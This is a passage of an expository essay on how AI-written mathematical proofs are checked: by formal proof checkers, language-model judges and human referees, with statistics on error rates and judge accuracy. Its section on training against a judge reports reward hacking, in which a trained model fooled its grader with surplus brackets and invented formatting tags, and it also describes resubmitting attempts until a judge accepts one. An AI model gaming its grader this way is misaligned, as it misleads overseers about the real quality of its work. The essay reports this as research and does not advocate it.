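PROOFGRID's results suggest that a model can apply a rule inconsistently. GPT-5 marked one proof wrong because a step implicitly removed a double negation, which was a fair criticism under the rules of NDL. In another proof, it accepted a step with the same structure and the same fault. If invalid steps came from not knowing a rule, the errors should be consistent, and someone could find them by testing the model on each rule.

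GPT-5.2 was inconsistent about a simpler idea. Some rules of NDL need two formulas that are complements, meaning that one is the negation of the other. Under the prompt's definition, the order doesn't matter, so B complements "not B" and "not B" complements B. GPT-5.2 rejected a correct step, claiming that "not B" does not complement "not not B". It accepted the same pattern in at least four other proofs, and in a fifth it explained at length why B does complement "not B".

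Models sometimes contradict themselves within a single answer. GPT-4.1 reported an error in a correct proof, then concluded in capital letters, while describing the error, that there was none. Its verdict at the top of the answer was still that the proof was wrong. Grok-4 once argued with itself for a page, using "wait" ten times, before deciding that the proof was probably correct.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability. It includes the tendency of models, described earlier, to write proof steps that they reject when given those steps alone. They measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index, which shows how consistent a model's outputs are across related tasks. For example, it can compare the inferences in a model's proofs with the model's answers when asked separately whether each conclusion follows. A model that made the same mistake about a rule everywhere would still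 be perfectly stable. Even the top models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well.

People make careless errors too, but those who notice that they have rejected their own proof usually settle on one view. Asking a model whether it accepts a rule reveals little about whether its next proof will follow that rule. A user therefore can't verify a proof by quizzing the model on the principles behind it, and a person or a program has to check the steps as written.

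Arkoudas and Batzoglou expect the specific quirks they recorded to be short-lived, and progress between 2024 and early 2026 supports that expectation. A benchmark built from meaningless letters, in a language the models had never seen, is also arguably unlike the work people want models to do. Evidence from research mathematics doesn't have this weakness.

### A wrong sign in a research paper

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a test called First Proof, with ten questions from their own research whose answers they had proved but not yet published. OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts and thought six were probably right. After outside mathematicians commented, the company concluded that one of the six was wrong.

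On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, which Retraction Watch describes as covering purported progress on 372 problems. Some of the problems are famous. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a group of papers titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors", about how many colors are needed to paint every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Other papers concern how fast a computer can multiply matrices or whether randomness helps programs that have very little memory. According to the accompanying notes, the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

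OpenAI announced the withdrawal of three papers on 7 October in the repository's change log. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The argument took a sign to be +1 where the paper's own convention makes it −1. One of the three papers is about "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional shapes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

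Signs like this come from conventions about order. In some kinds of algebra, swapping two factors changes the sign of a product, so a × b equals −(b × a), and authors have to choose which order counts as positive. The choice is arbitrary, but everything afterwards has to follow it. A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof. For example, if a proof divides by 1 + s, where s is either +1 or −1, the step is valid when s is +1, but when s is −1 it divides by zero and the proof fails. The two versions differ on the page by one short stroke, and the surrounding prose can be identical.

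None of the three papers had a formal proof. In Lean, the author would have had to define the sign and then prove that it equals +1. No such proof exists when the definition makes the sign −1, so the kernel would have rejected any attempt, and the error could not have passed unnoticed into the two later papers.

OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts in the first 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). A correction can fix anything from a misprint to a flawed proof, so these 14 are weaker evidence than the three withdrawals.

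The model behind these papers was far stronger than those in PROOFGRID, but its mistake was far more elementary than the mathematics around it. Very few people can follow an argument about Weil classes, but the mistake involved only the difference between +1 and −1. Like GPT-5's proof about A and C, the October paper looked sophisticated but depended on a wrong step that a patient beginner could have caught if told which step to check.

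### How small error rates add up

A model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right will, as calculated earlier, usually make an error somewhere in a thousand-step proof. Halving the length helps less than one might hope. If the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 500 are correct is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a model made an error in one of every 1,000 steps on average, and the errors were independent, about 39% of its 500-step arguments would contain at least one error. Reducing that share to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

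Arkoudas and Batzoglou use similar arithmetic to explain why, as length increases, masking gets harder faster than checking does. At 60 steps, a success rate of 99.9% per step gives a 94% chance of a perfect result, but 99% gives only about 55%. It would be hard to tell these two rates apart by reading a few samples. A typical long masking problem has up to about 650 missing items, and GPT-5.4 completed 38% of the problems. If its errors were independent, it restored each item correctly about 99.85% of the time, so a model with a low score may still be getting nearly every item right.

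Real errors are not independent, though, as PROOFGRID's figures show. In the circuit task, the lenient checker found 5.7 slips per 100 lines that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. If the slips had been independent, only about 3% of 60-line proofs would have had none. But 44% of the model's proofs passed the strict checker, so the slips must have been concentrated in some of the proofs.

Errors can bunch together because a model that misreads a convention may repeat the mistake throughout a proof. Most of the slips that DeepSeek's R1 model made in gap-filling, for instance, were omissions of the outer parentheses of a long formula. For the same error rate per step, bunching can greatly reduce the number of proofs affected. Suppose 100 proofs of 500 steps each contain 50 errors in total. If the errors fall independently, about 39 proofs contain at least one. If they come in bunches of ten, with each bunch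 in a different proof, only five do.

The simple formula can be too pessimistic for reasons other than bunching and the repairs that models make to their own work. Some steps are unnecessary, so an error in one of them doesn't affect the conclusion, although a proof checker would still reject the step. Proof length also had almost no relation to whether GPT-5.4 completed the long gap-filling problems in PROOFGRID. The researchers suspect that the size of the gaps mattered more.

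But dependence can also make matters worse, because an error in one result passes to every later argument that uses it, as the sign error did in October. Each of the two dependent papers could have been correct in every step of its own and still have proved nothing. This is especially dangerous when a model produces hundreds of connected papers at once, because the later ones can build on the earlier ones before anybody has read either.

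So 61% is not a forecast for any real proof. The calculation shows that a model's reliability per step, even if very high, isn't enough to justify trusting a long argument. We would also need to know how the errors cluster, how many of them the model catches, and which results depend on which, and nobody knows these things for a new proof of an open problem.

### Whether three in 722 is a good record

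The October release supports a more favorable reading. Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, were withdrawn, all because of one mistake. Another 14 were corrected, which brings the total to 17, or 2.4%, though some of those corrections may have been trivial. OpenAI had warned that problems were possible and withdrew the faulty papers within a day. If 0.4% were the true error rate, a reader could be fairly confident in any one of the papers.

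However, the 0.4% includes only papers in which somebody had found a fatal error by the end of the first day. It would be the error rate only if people had checked all 722 papers closely and missed nothing. They can't have done that in 24 hours, because a single research paper can take a specialist weeks to check. If specialists had examined 72 of the papers, including the three with known errors, the rate among those examined would be about 4%. If the rest were similar, we would expect about 30 faulty papers in all.

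That estimate could be wrong in either direction. People may have checked the most surprising claims first, where errors are more likely, in which case the unread papers would be more reliable than the sample. Or the first errors found may have been the easiest to spot, while subtler ones remain undetected. Three failures with a single cause are also too few to support much statistical inference.

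The strength of the evidence also varies widely across the papers in the release. About a third of the results came with formal proofs in Lean. For these, an invalid step is no longer the main worry, provided that the Lean file states the same theorem as the paper, which in some cases it does not. For the other two thirds, the evidence was the model's prose and whatever checking OpenAI had done before publication, which had missed the sign error. An average over all 722 therefore makes the unformalized papers look safer than the evidence warrants.

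Even an accurate average would help some users more than others. A historian of mathematics might be content to know that about 98% of the papers are sound, but someone building on a particular theorem needs to know whether that theorem and everything it cites are correct. If each paper independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on ten papers has about an 18% chance of relying on at least one that is wrong. Reducing that risk requires checking those ten papers, however good the record of the other 712 is.

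## A second language model as the checker

A model judge is a language model used to check whether a piece of reasoning is correct. It may be the model that wrote the argument or a different one. It reads ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the argument into a formal language first. Developers use judges to grade benchmarks, to train other models and to filter drafts. How far a judge's approval can be trusted depends on how often it passes wrong proofs and how many of the proofs it reads are wrong.

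### The prompt and the vote

The simplest judge gets a prompt containing the problem, the proof and some instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests several prompts. In a typical one, the model must analyze the solution, point out any flaws, and finish with the word CORRECT or INCORRECT. Some prompts add a marking scheme or a reference solution, but neither exists for a new theorem.

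Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge may pass a proof on one run and reject it on the next. Users therefore often run the judge several times. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, runs GPT-5.5 three times and accepts a proof that passes at least twice. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses eight runs and accepts a proof only if it passes all of them. This stricter rule catches more errors, because a subtle flaw may come up in only one run, but it also rejects more correct proofs. If a judge passes a correct proof 95% of the time and its runs are independent, all eight will pass it only 66% of the time.

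Designers can tune a judge's prompt on proofs that experts have already graded. For *TCS-BENCH* (2026), experts prepared 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs for this purpose. That sample is large enough to expose a bad prompt but too small to establish a very low error rate. A judge that rejected all 50 incorrect proofs might still accept nearly 6% of such proofs in the long run.

### Making the judge expand each step

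A more demanding design, described in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), requires the judge to split the proof into steps and write a longer derivation of each step before approving it. The judge must also list what each derivation uses, and any outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source. It can call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then has to reconsider that finding. It accepts the proof once it has verified every step. If it gets stuck on a step and makes no progress in five further attempts, it rejects the proof.

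Unlike a proof checker, this design has no fixed rule for deciding whether an expansion is valid, and the model that writes the expansion also approves it.

Sun tried the method on 21 proofs from First Proof, the set of research questions from February 2026. Ten were flawed. Over three trials, a plain GPT-5.4 judge caught an average of 7.67 of them, while the expanding judge caught all ten every time. But a simpler judge that read the proof one sentence at a time caught nine. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading in smaller steps. The sample is also small. A judge that misses one flawed proof in five would still catch ten in a row about 11% of the time.

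The expanding judge passed only 8 of the 11 valid proofs. Two of the three it rejected divided by matrix entries that the problem's definition allowed to be zero. Specialists assume these entries are positive. A proof checker would also have rejected both proofs until someone added that assumption to the problem statement.

### How accurate judges are

In April 2026 Naik and colleagues tested six models as judges of proofs for competition-level problems. Language models had written the proofs, and a proof counted as correct only if human experts had given it full marks. The judges had no reference solution. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were leading models at the time, and the other four were smaller models that anyone can download.

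The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of correct proofs that the judge accepts and the percentage of wrong proofs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Scores averaged over three prompts ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, one of the small models, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in consistency, meaning how often three runs on the same proof gave the same verdict. The small models were up to 25 percentage points behind on this measure.

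The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Telling GPT-5.2 to evaluate the proof strictly, step by step, lowered its balanced accuracy by about 27 points because it started rejecting correct proofs. A judge's error rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a user who rewrites the prompt can no longer rely on the published figure.

When the judges wrongly accepted a proof, they often failed in one of two ways. Some restated the invalid step and approved it. Others identified a missing argument, supplied it, and then passed the proof as if the author had written it. Naik and colleagues used this second behavior by prompting the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs.

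An AI coding agent also searched for a set of prompts for checking proofs for different weaknesses. With 12 such prompts, the small model GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once. With the harshest prompt alone, it did so in 108. But rejecting every proof that fails under any prompt would also discard many correct proofs, since the model rejected up to 37% of them under a single prompt. The final system takes 12 votes and accepts a proof if at least eight are passes. On one of the three sets of proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs under this system, while GPT-5.2 accepted 5% at high effort with an ordinary prompt.

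Language models do worse at checking harder proofs. In July 2026 Kong and colleagues published 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, all labeled by experts.

| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
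| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing undergraduate proofs in the same study, yet it accepted more than 60% of the flawed ones. The researchers had kept only proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so these rates are too pessimistic for ordinary proofs. They are more relevant to plausible proofs with subtle errors, the ones that most need checking. Models could also reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis.

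Other studies also find that judges tend to be lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, the model Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic graders, reports that model judges generally lean toward accepting, though some are too strict.

Model judges are even worse at deciding how serious an error is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. Under ordinary grading, no model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 grades improved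 on a single grade by only about 5%.

The models of late 2026 do much better on at least one kind of task. *MedPhysBench* (November 2026) tests whether models notice errors in medical physics calculations, such as radiation doses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. But most of the planted errors were large, and a short calculation is easier to check than a research proof.

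### When the grader or the answer key is wrong

Automatic grading can also mark correct work wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review 250 questions, from four benchmarks, that GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly failed. The model had made a mistake on only 12. In 143 cases the question or its answer key was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer.

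One problem was to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth. The model's answer was P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the answer key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grader compared the written forms and gave no credit. Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from two benchmarks that match answers by fixed rules. A model judge is better at this because it can recognize that two expressions are equal. On the two benchmarks that used a language model in grading, only seven of 120 rejections were the grader's fault.

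But 104 of those 120 rejections came from faulty questions or answer keys, which a better grader could not have fixed. One key gave −√2 for the ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, while the model had correctly answered 2 − √2. The benchmark was the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam. When the physicists removed the faulty questions and ran the evaluation again, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%.

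This audit covered only rejected answers, so it does not measure how often the graders accepted wrong ones, which is the more serious failure for anyone relying on a result. The study still shows that a judge's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its answer key. A new theorem has no answer key, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

### How many accepted proofs are correct

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, which is close to what the newest models achieved in medical physics. If it reads 1,000 proofs and 900 are correct, it passes 855 correct proofs and five wrong ones, so 99.4% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

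Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 proofs are correct. The same judge passes 19 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones, so only about 28% of the proofs it accepts are correct. The judge is as accurate as before, but the 5% of wrong proofs that it passes now outnumber the correct ones.

The table shows the same calculation for other shares of correct proofs. The last column uses GPT-5.5's rates from July, when it passed 78.9% of the correct proofs and 26.7% of the flawed ones.

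| Share of attempts that are correct | Accepted proofs that are correct, 95%/5% judge | Accepted proofs that are correct, GPT-5.5's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 24.7% |
| 2% | 27.9% | 5.7% |

Success rates in research can be low. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 of mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures, all listed as open. After expert review, the researchers counted only 13 as addressed, or just under 2%, and eight of those already had a solution in the literature. Newer models succeed more often. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. That suggests a success rate of around 9%, if all the results are correct. Nobody knows the success rate in advance for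 a new set of open problems, so even a user who knows exactly how accurate the judge is can't work out how far to trust its approval.

### Judges that share mistakes

An obvious remedy is to add a second judge. If each judge passes 5% of wrong proofs and their errors are independent, both will pass only

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of them. With 20 correct proofs in 1,000, the two judges together would accept about 18 correct proofs and two or three wrong ones, so about 88% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

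But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges each err 8% of the time with this correlation, the chance that the second errs where the first has erred is

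0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60

Suppose the second judge likewise passes 60% of the wrong proofs that the first one passed. Together they pass 3% of wrong proofs, 12 times as many as independent judges would. With 20 correct proofs in 1,000, they accept about 18 correct proofs and 29 wrong ones, so only about 38% of the accepted proofs are correct. The second judge helps, but far less than an independent one would. The 60% comes from comparisons between answers, so the figure for proofs could be higher or lower.

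Using a second judge from another company may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small ones were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached on their own.

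Shared errors also make a large panel less useful. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. For the three leading models, this comes to 1.4 independent votes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar result, in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Earlier work suggests that the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate pairs did so more often. A judge that shares a model's wrong answer will mark it correct. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also repeated nearly all the confident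 errors of a model with a different design, built specifically for grading.

High agreement between model judges is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of formal statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had approved. This could mean that nearly all the approvals were right or that both models missed the same faults, and the vote count is not enough to tell which.

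Repeated checks by the best available language models can all miss the same error in a mathematics paper. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of checks. A system called OSVerify then found one, although it was running the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. Liu's own group develops the system and this is a selected example, so it can't show how often the method works.

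### Training against a judge

So far, the model writing the proofs has not been trained to get past the judge. Developers can train it that way by using the judge's scores. The model writes many answers, and the developers adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Valid reasoning raises the score, but so does anything else the judge mistakes for valid reasoning, and the model learns to produce that instead if it is easier to learn.

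*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on school-level word problems while a small language model judged its answers. The judge could see the correct answer to each problem. Its scores soon climbed sharply, but the trained model's real accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to fool the judge by filling its answers with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. A stronger judge is harder to fool, and the paper's own method prevented most of the damage, as did a standard technique that keeps the model close to its original behavior. But these methods only limit how far a model can exploit the judge's errors, which remain.

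The effect can be harder to see than stray brackets. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a judge that scores individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in score disappeared. Rephrasing does not change whether an argument is valid, so much of the gain must have come from style.

Selection does something similar without any training. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but keeps submitting new attempts until the judge accepts one. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is

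1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a second language model checks 20 flawed proofs and accepts one, the accepted proof is the one whose flaw was hardest for the model to detect. A sound proof checker would reject all of them, however many there were.

*TCSAlgBench* guards against this by separating the two jobs. One judge's comments guide the model's search for a proof, and separate runs of a judge, which haven't seen that discussion, decide whether to accept it. One author checked ten accepted proofs by hand and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is again small. The separation also works less well if both judges tend to miss the same errors.

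### When a judge is enough

One advantage of judges is that they can read an argument in any subject as its author wrote it, including one about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define. They also cost little to run, and Naik and colleagues found that even small models can come close to the leading ones with well-chosen prompts. Judges are improving too. On the July test, GPT-5.5 accepted more of the correct proofs and rejected more of the flawed ones than GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. Judges can also use formal tools. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged 88.3% of olympiad proofs on its own, and 93.7% when a system split each proof into parts and added formal evidence about them.

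A judge's objections are also more useful than its approval. If a judge points to line 40 and explains why it doesn't follow, the author can check that line without having to trust the judge. This is how Idrissi uses models. When a judge reports no errors, the author has no specific objection to check.

A language model judge is enough if most of the proofs are likely to be correct and a mistake would do little harm, as with practice problems in a course. It is also enough for choosing which drafts to check more closely, as long as someone does so before relying on them. And it can be enough for estimating an average, such as the share of proofs that are correct. In *TCS-BENCH*, the automatic judge passed 68% of the proofs by GPT-5.6 Pro. If that judge passed 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, the true share would be (0.68 − 0.05)/0.90, or 70%, but this correction can't identify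 which of the accepted proofs are wrong.

A model judge's approval is not enough for someone who wants to build on one particular answer to an open problem, especially if the same judge screened many attempts before one passed. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) goes further and argues that a proof never needs a judge if someone can formalize it, because Lean can then check it with almost no effort. The check does take little effort, but writing the formal proof takes much more, and most of OpenAI's October results came without one. For those papers, a judge may be the only quick check available. Liu reports that in 11 of the preprints, OSVerify, running GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Mathematicians can check each of those mistakes for themselves. If OSVerify found no mistakes in one of the other papers, that would be much weaker evidence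 that the paper was correct.

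## Human readers as the checker

Mathematicians have long relied on people to check proofs. A journal editor sends a paper to a referee in the same field, who reports whether the argument holds, and other readers may find errors after publication. A referee doesn't need a formal proof to notice that a definition looks odd or that a result contradicts a known example. But human checking is slow, and only a few people are qualified to check any given paper.

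### How much experts can read

In November 2026, within hours, mathematicians learned of two manuscripts on the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One was a 17-million-line Lean proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude, and the checker returned a result almost at once. The other was a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo of Stanford wrote without AI. According to Number 10's *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (2026), the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing Masullo's manuscript for months. It was still being heavily revised, and experts could not yet judge whether its method worked. Number 10 is the blog of Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who has criticized formal verification since the 1970s.

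OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts. At two weeks each, which would be quick, one specialist would need 1,444 weeks, or about 30 working years, to check them all. The website Left to Solve lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to point AI agents at them. Number 10's *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026) cites media reports on 1 December that 2,616 had been solved. DeMillo objects that thousands of the machine-accepted submissions still need further review, and that many have already turned out to address the wrong question.

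Many mathematicians could share this work, but few of them can check any particular paper. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, express the limit as a ratio. If the experts in a field have *H* hours a year to spare and a competent review takes *a* hours, the field can review *H/a* claims a year. They are writing about reading formal statements, but the ratio applies equally to proofs. AI makes claims much easier to produce but doesn't give the experts more hours.

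Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, cite studies of mathematical peer review indicating that referees often don't check for correctness, let alone thoroughly. They also discuss the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages across many papers. Mathematicians who worked on the proof believe it contains many errors, but that experts could fix them all without substantial new mathematics. Their confidence comes from decades of work with the proof, and nobody has that experience with a proof a model has just written.

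So premise 2 holds for people as well as for models. Human reviewers miss errors even in proofs of famous theorems, and most of the new proofs will get little review.

### Errors where readers don't look

Tanswell and Berg argue that a model's proof is also harder to check than a person's. They borrow two terms from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person with a machine's help, such as a chess grandmaster who prepares with a computer but plays the match alone. In a reverse centaur, the machine makes the decisions and the person watches for mistakes, like a driver supervising a car's autopilot. A mathematician who checks a model's proof has much the same job as the driver, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

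Experienced readers save effort by knowing where to look. Some of the studies Tanswell and Berg cite suggest that referees judge the main idea of a proof, and whether its tools suit the problem, instead of reading every line. This works reasonably well with human authors, who tend to make familiar kinds of mistakes and seldom make them in the standard passages. But a model can make a mistake anywhere, even in a passage that no competent mathematician would get wrong, without any sign of the error in its prose.

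First Proof tested AI on mathematicians' unpublished research questions. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, team member Mohammed Abouzaid says the first round showed how difficult checking the answers can be. He describes mistakes that hardly anyone who understood the words would make. The team planned to hire anonymous reviewers for the second round.

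This argument is plausible, but it rests on expert testimony, and nobody has shown how large the effect is. A proper test would give referees proofs by people and by models, with similar numbers of errors, and compare how many errors they caught in each group. Eye-tracking studies offer some evidence against the argument, since they suggest that mathematicians do read line by line. The error behind October's withdrawals was also a wrong sign, which is a mistake people commonly make.

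Tanswell and Berg add that checking gets harder as models improve, because readers relax when errors are rare. Even so, the accepted proofs can become more reliable. Suppose that 20 of 100 proofs are wrong, and an alert reader catches 16 of those and accepts all the correct ones. Then four of the 84 accepted proofs are wrong, or 4.8%. Now suppose that a better model gets only two in 100 wrong, and a bored reader catches 30% of the errors. On average 1.4 wrong proofs get through, about 1.4% of those accepted. The second set is more reliable almost entirely because the model made fewer errors. Reading cut the share of wrong proofs by about three quarters in the first case and by less than a third in the second.

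A proof checker tests line 900 exactly as it tests line 1. Tanswell and Berg answer that a language model usually has to translate the prose into the formal language first, so the translation becomes the weak point. They are right about the prose, because a successful check of the formal version does not mean that the original argument was correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. But a theorem needs only one valid proof, so if the formal statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the theorem is true even if the prose contains a mistake.

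### Proof as a social process

An older objection to formal checking comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). The paper argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process rather than line-by-line checking, in which they read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it, generalize it and use it in their own work. It concluded that formal verification would not do for computing what proof does for mathematics, because the verification of a program was long, mechanical and unreadable, and nobody would put it through that process.

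The 1979 paper annoyed many computer scientists. Lipton (2019) took the title of *A Polemical Overreach?* from a complaint he received while an editor was preparing to reprint the paper among the classics of the field. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity but replied that formal verification can support the collaboration. Kallel and El Louadi agree with the paper that a proof nobody reads convinces nobody, but they do not agree that this made mechanical checking pointless. Even the claim they accept seems too strong, since Friedman, for one, believes Lean-verified results that he has not studied.

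The social process has limited capacity too. According to the 1979 paper, as quoted by Koenig (2014) in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, "only a tiny fraction" of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year come to be understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians. Presumably only the author and perhaps a referee or two have checked the rest. For those theorems, a proof checker would be an alternative to this much more limited review, not to decades of use by a whole community.

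DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject six weeks after OpenAI's October release. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort while human attention remains finite, so readers flooded with manuscripts will fail to separate the good ones from the bad. They group their objections to machine-checked proof into specification, regress and utility. The first two concern whether a checked result is true, while the third would remain even if every checked result were true.

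### Objections about truth

The specification objection is that someone still has to check the definitions. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. In 1750 Euler had no precise way to exclude such solids, and mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples and debate to reach a rigorous definition. A proof checker can't supply such a definition, and if a model writes one that is slightly wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong objects.

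This objection is serious, but it also applies to prose proofs. Euler's readers had an ordinary proof, and it did not settle which solids the theorem covered. A formal version would have required someone to write down the definition, which a skeptic could then test on a picture frame, though a person would still have to decide whether the theorem should cover the frame.

Formal checking reduces how much a human checker has to read. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files that OpenAI published with ten results in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, about 1/379 as much. A program can filter out the invalid proofs, leaving experts to read the statements of those that remain. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* describes this kind of quick, rigorous check as a way for experts to cope with the growing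 volume of research.

The August release also shows where the filter stops helping. One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, in the theory of von Neumann algebras. Within a day, a critic claimed that the construction lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others found an apparent error in the critique, and some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, the dispute was still unresolved. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell from the public record, no qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant. Such a reader would have needed to know both Lean and von Neumann algebras, because the file defined 22 terms of its own instead of using reviewed definitions from Mathlib.

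Checking went better in May, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. They had presumably seen the proof before the announcement, so the timing is little evidence of how fast they read it, and two cases can't establish a general rule. But the contrast fits Kallel and El Louadi's view that the bottleneck is finding a willing expert, since each result in August required less reading than the one in May.

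Automatic checking also removes an accidental safeguard. Someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and is likely to notice if the theorem is about the wrong ones. When a program checks the proof, someone still has to examine the theorem's statement separately, which is less rewarding because they don't learn the proof technique.

The regress objection is that the checker itself needs checking. A kernel is software that runs on other software, and DeMillo and Lipton cite bugs that people found in Lean in 2026. The objection bears directly on whether a checked theorem is true, and the answer depends on the particular checker. But human review has the same regress, since somebody would have to check the referee. DeMillo and Lipton also make the chain of trust look longer than it is by including the model's own reasoning, which the kernel doesn't rely on when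 it checks the proof. They present OpenAI's withdrawal of three papers as proof of a fragile pipeline, but none of those papers had been through a proof checker.

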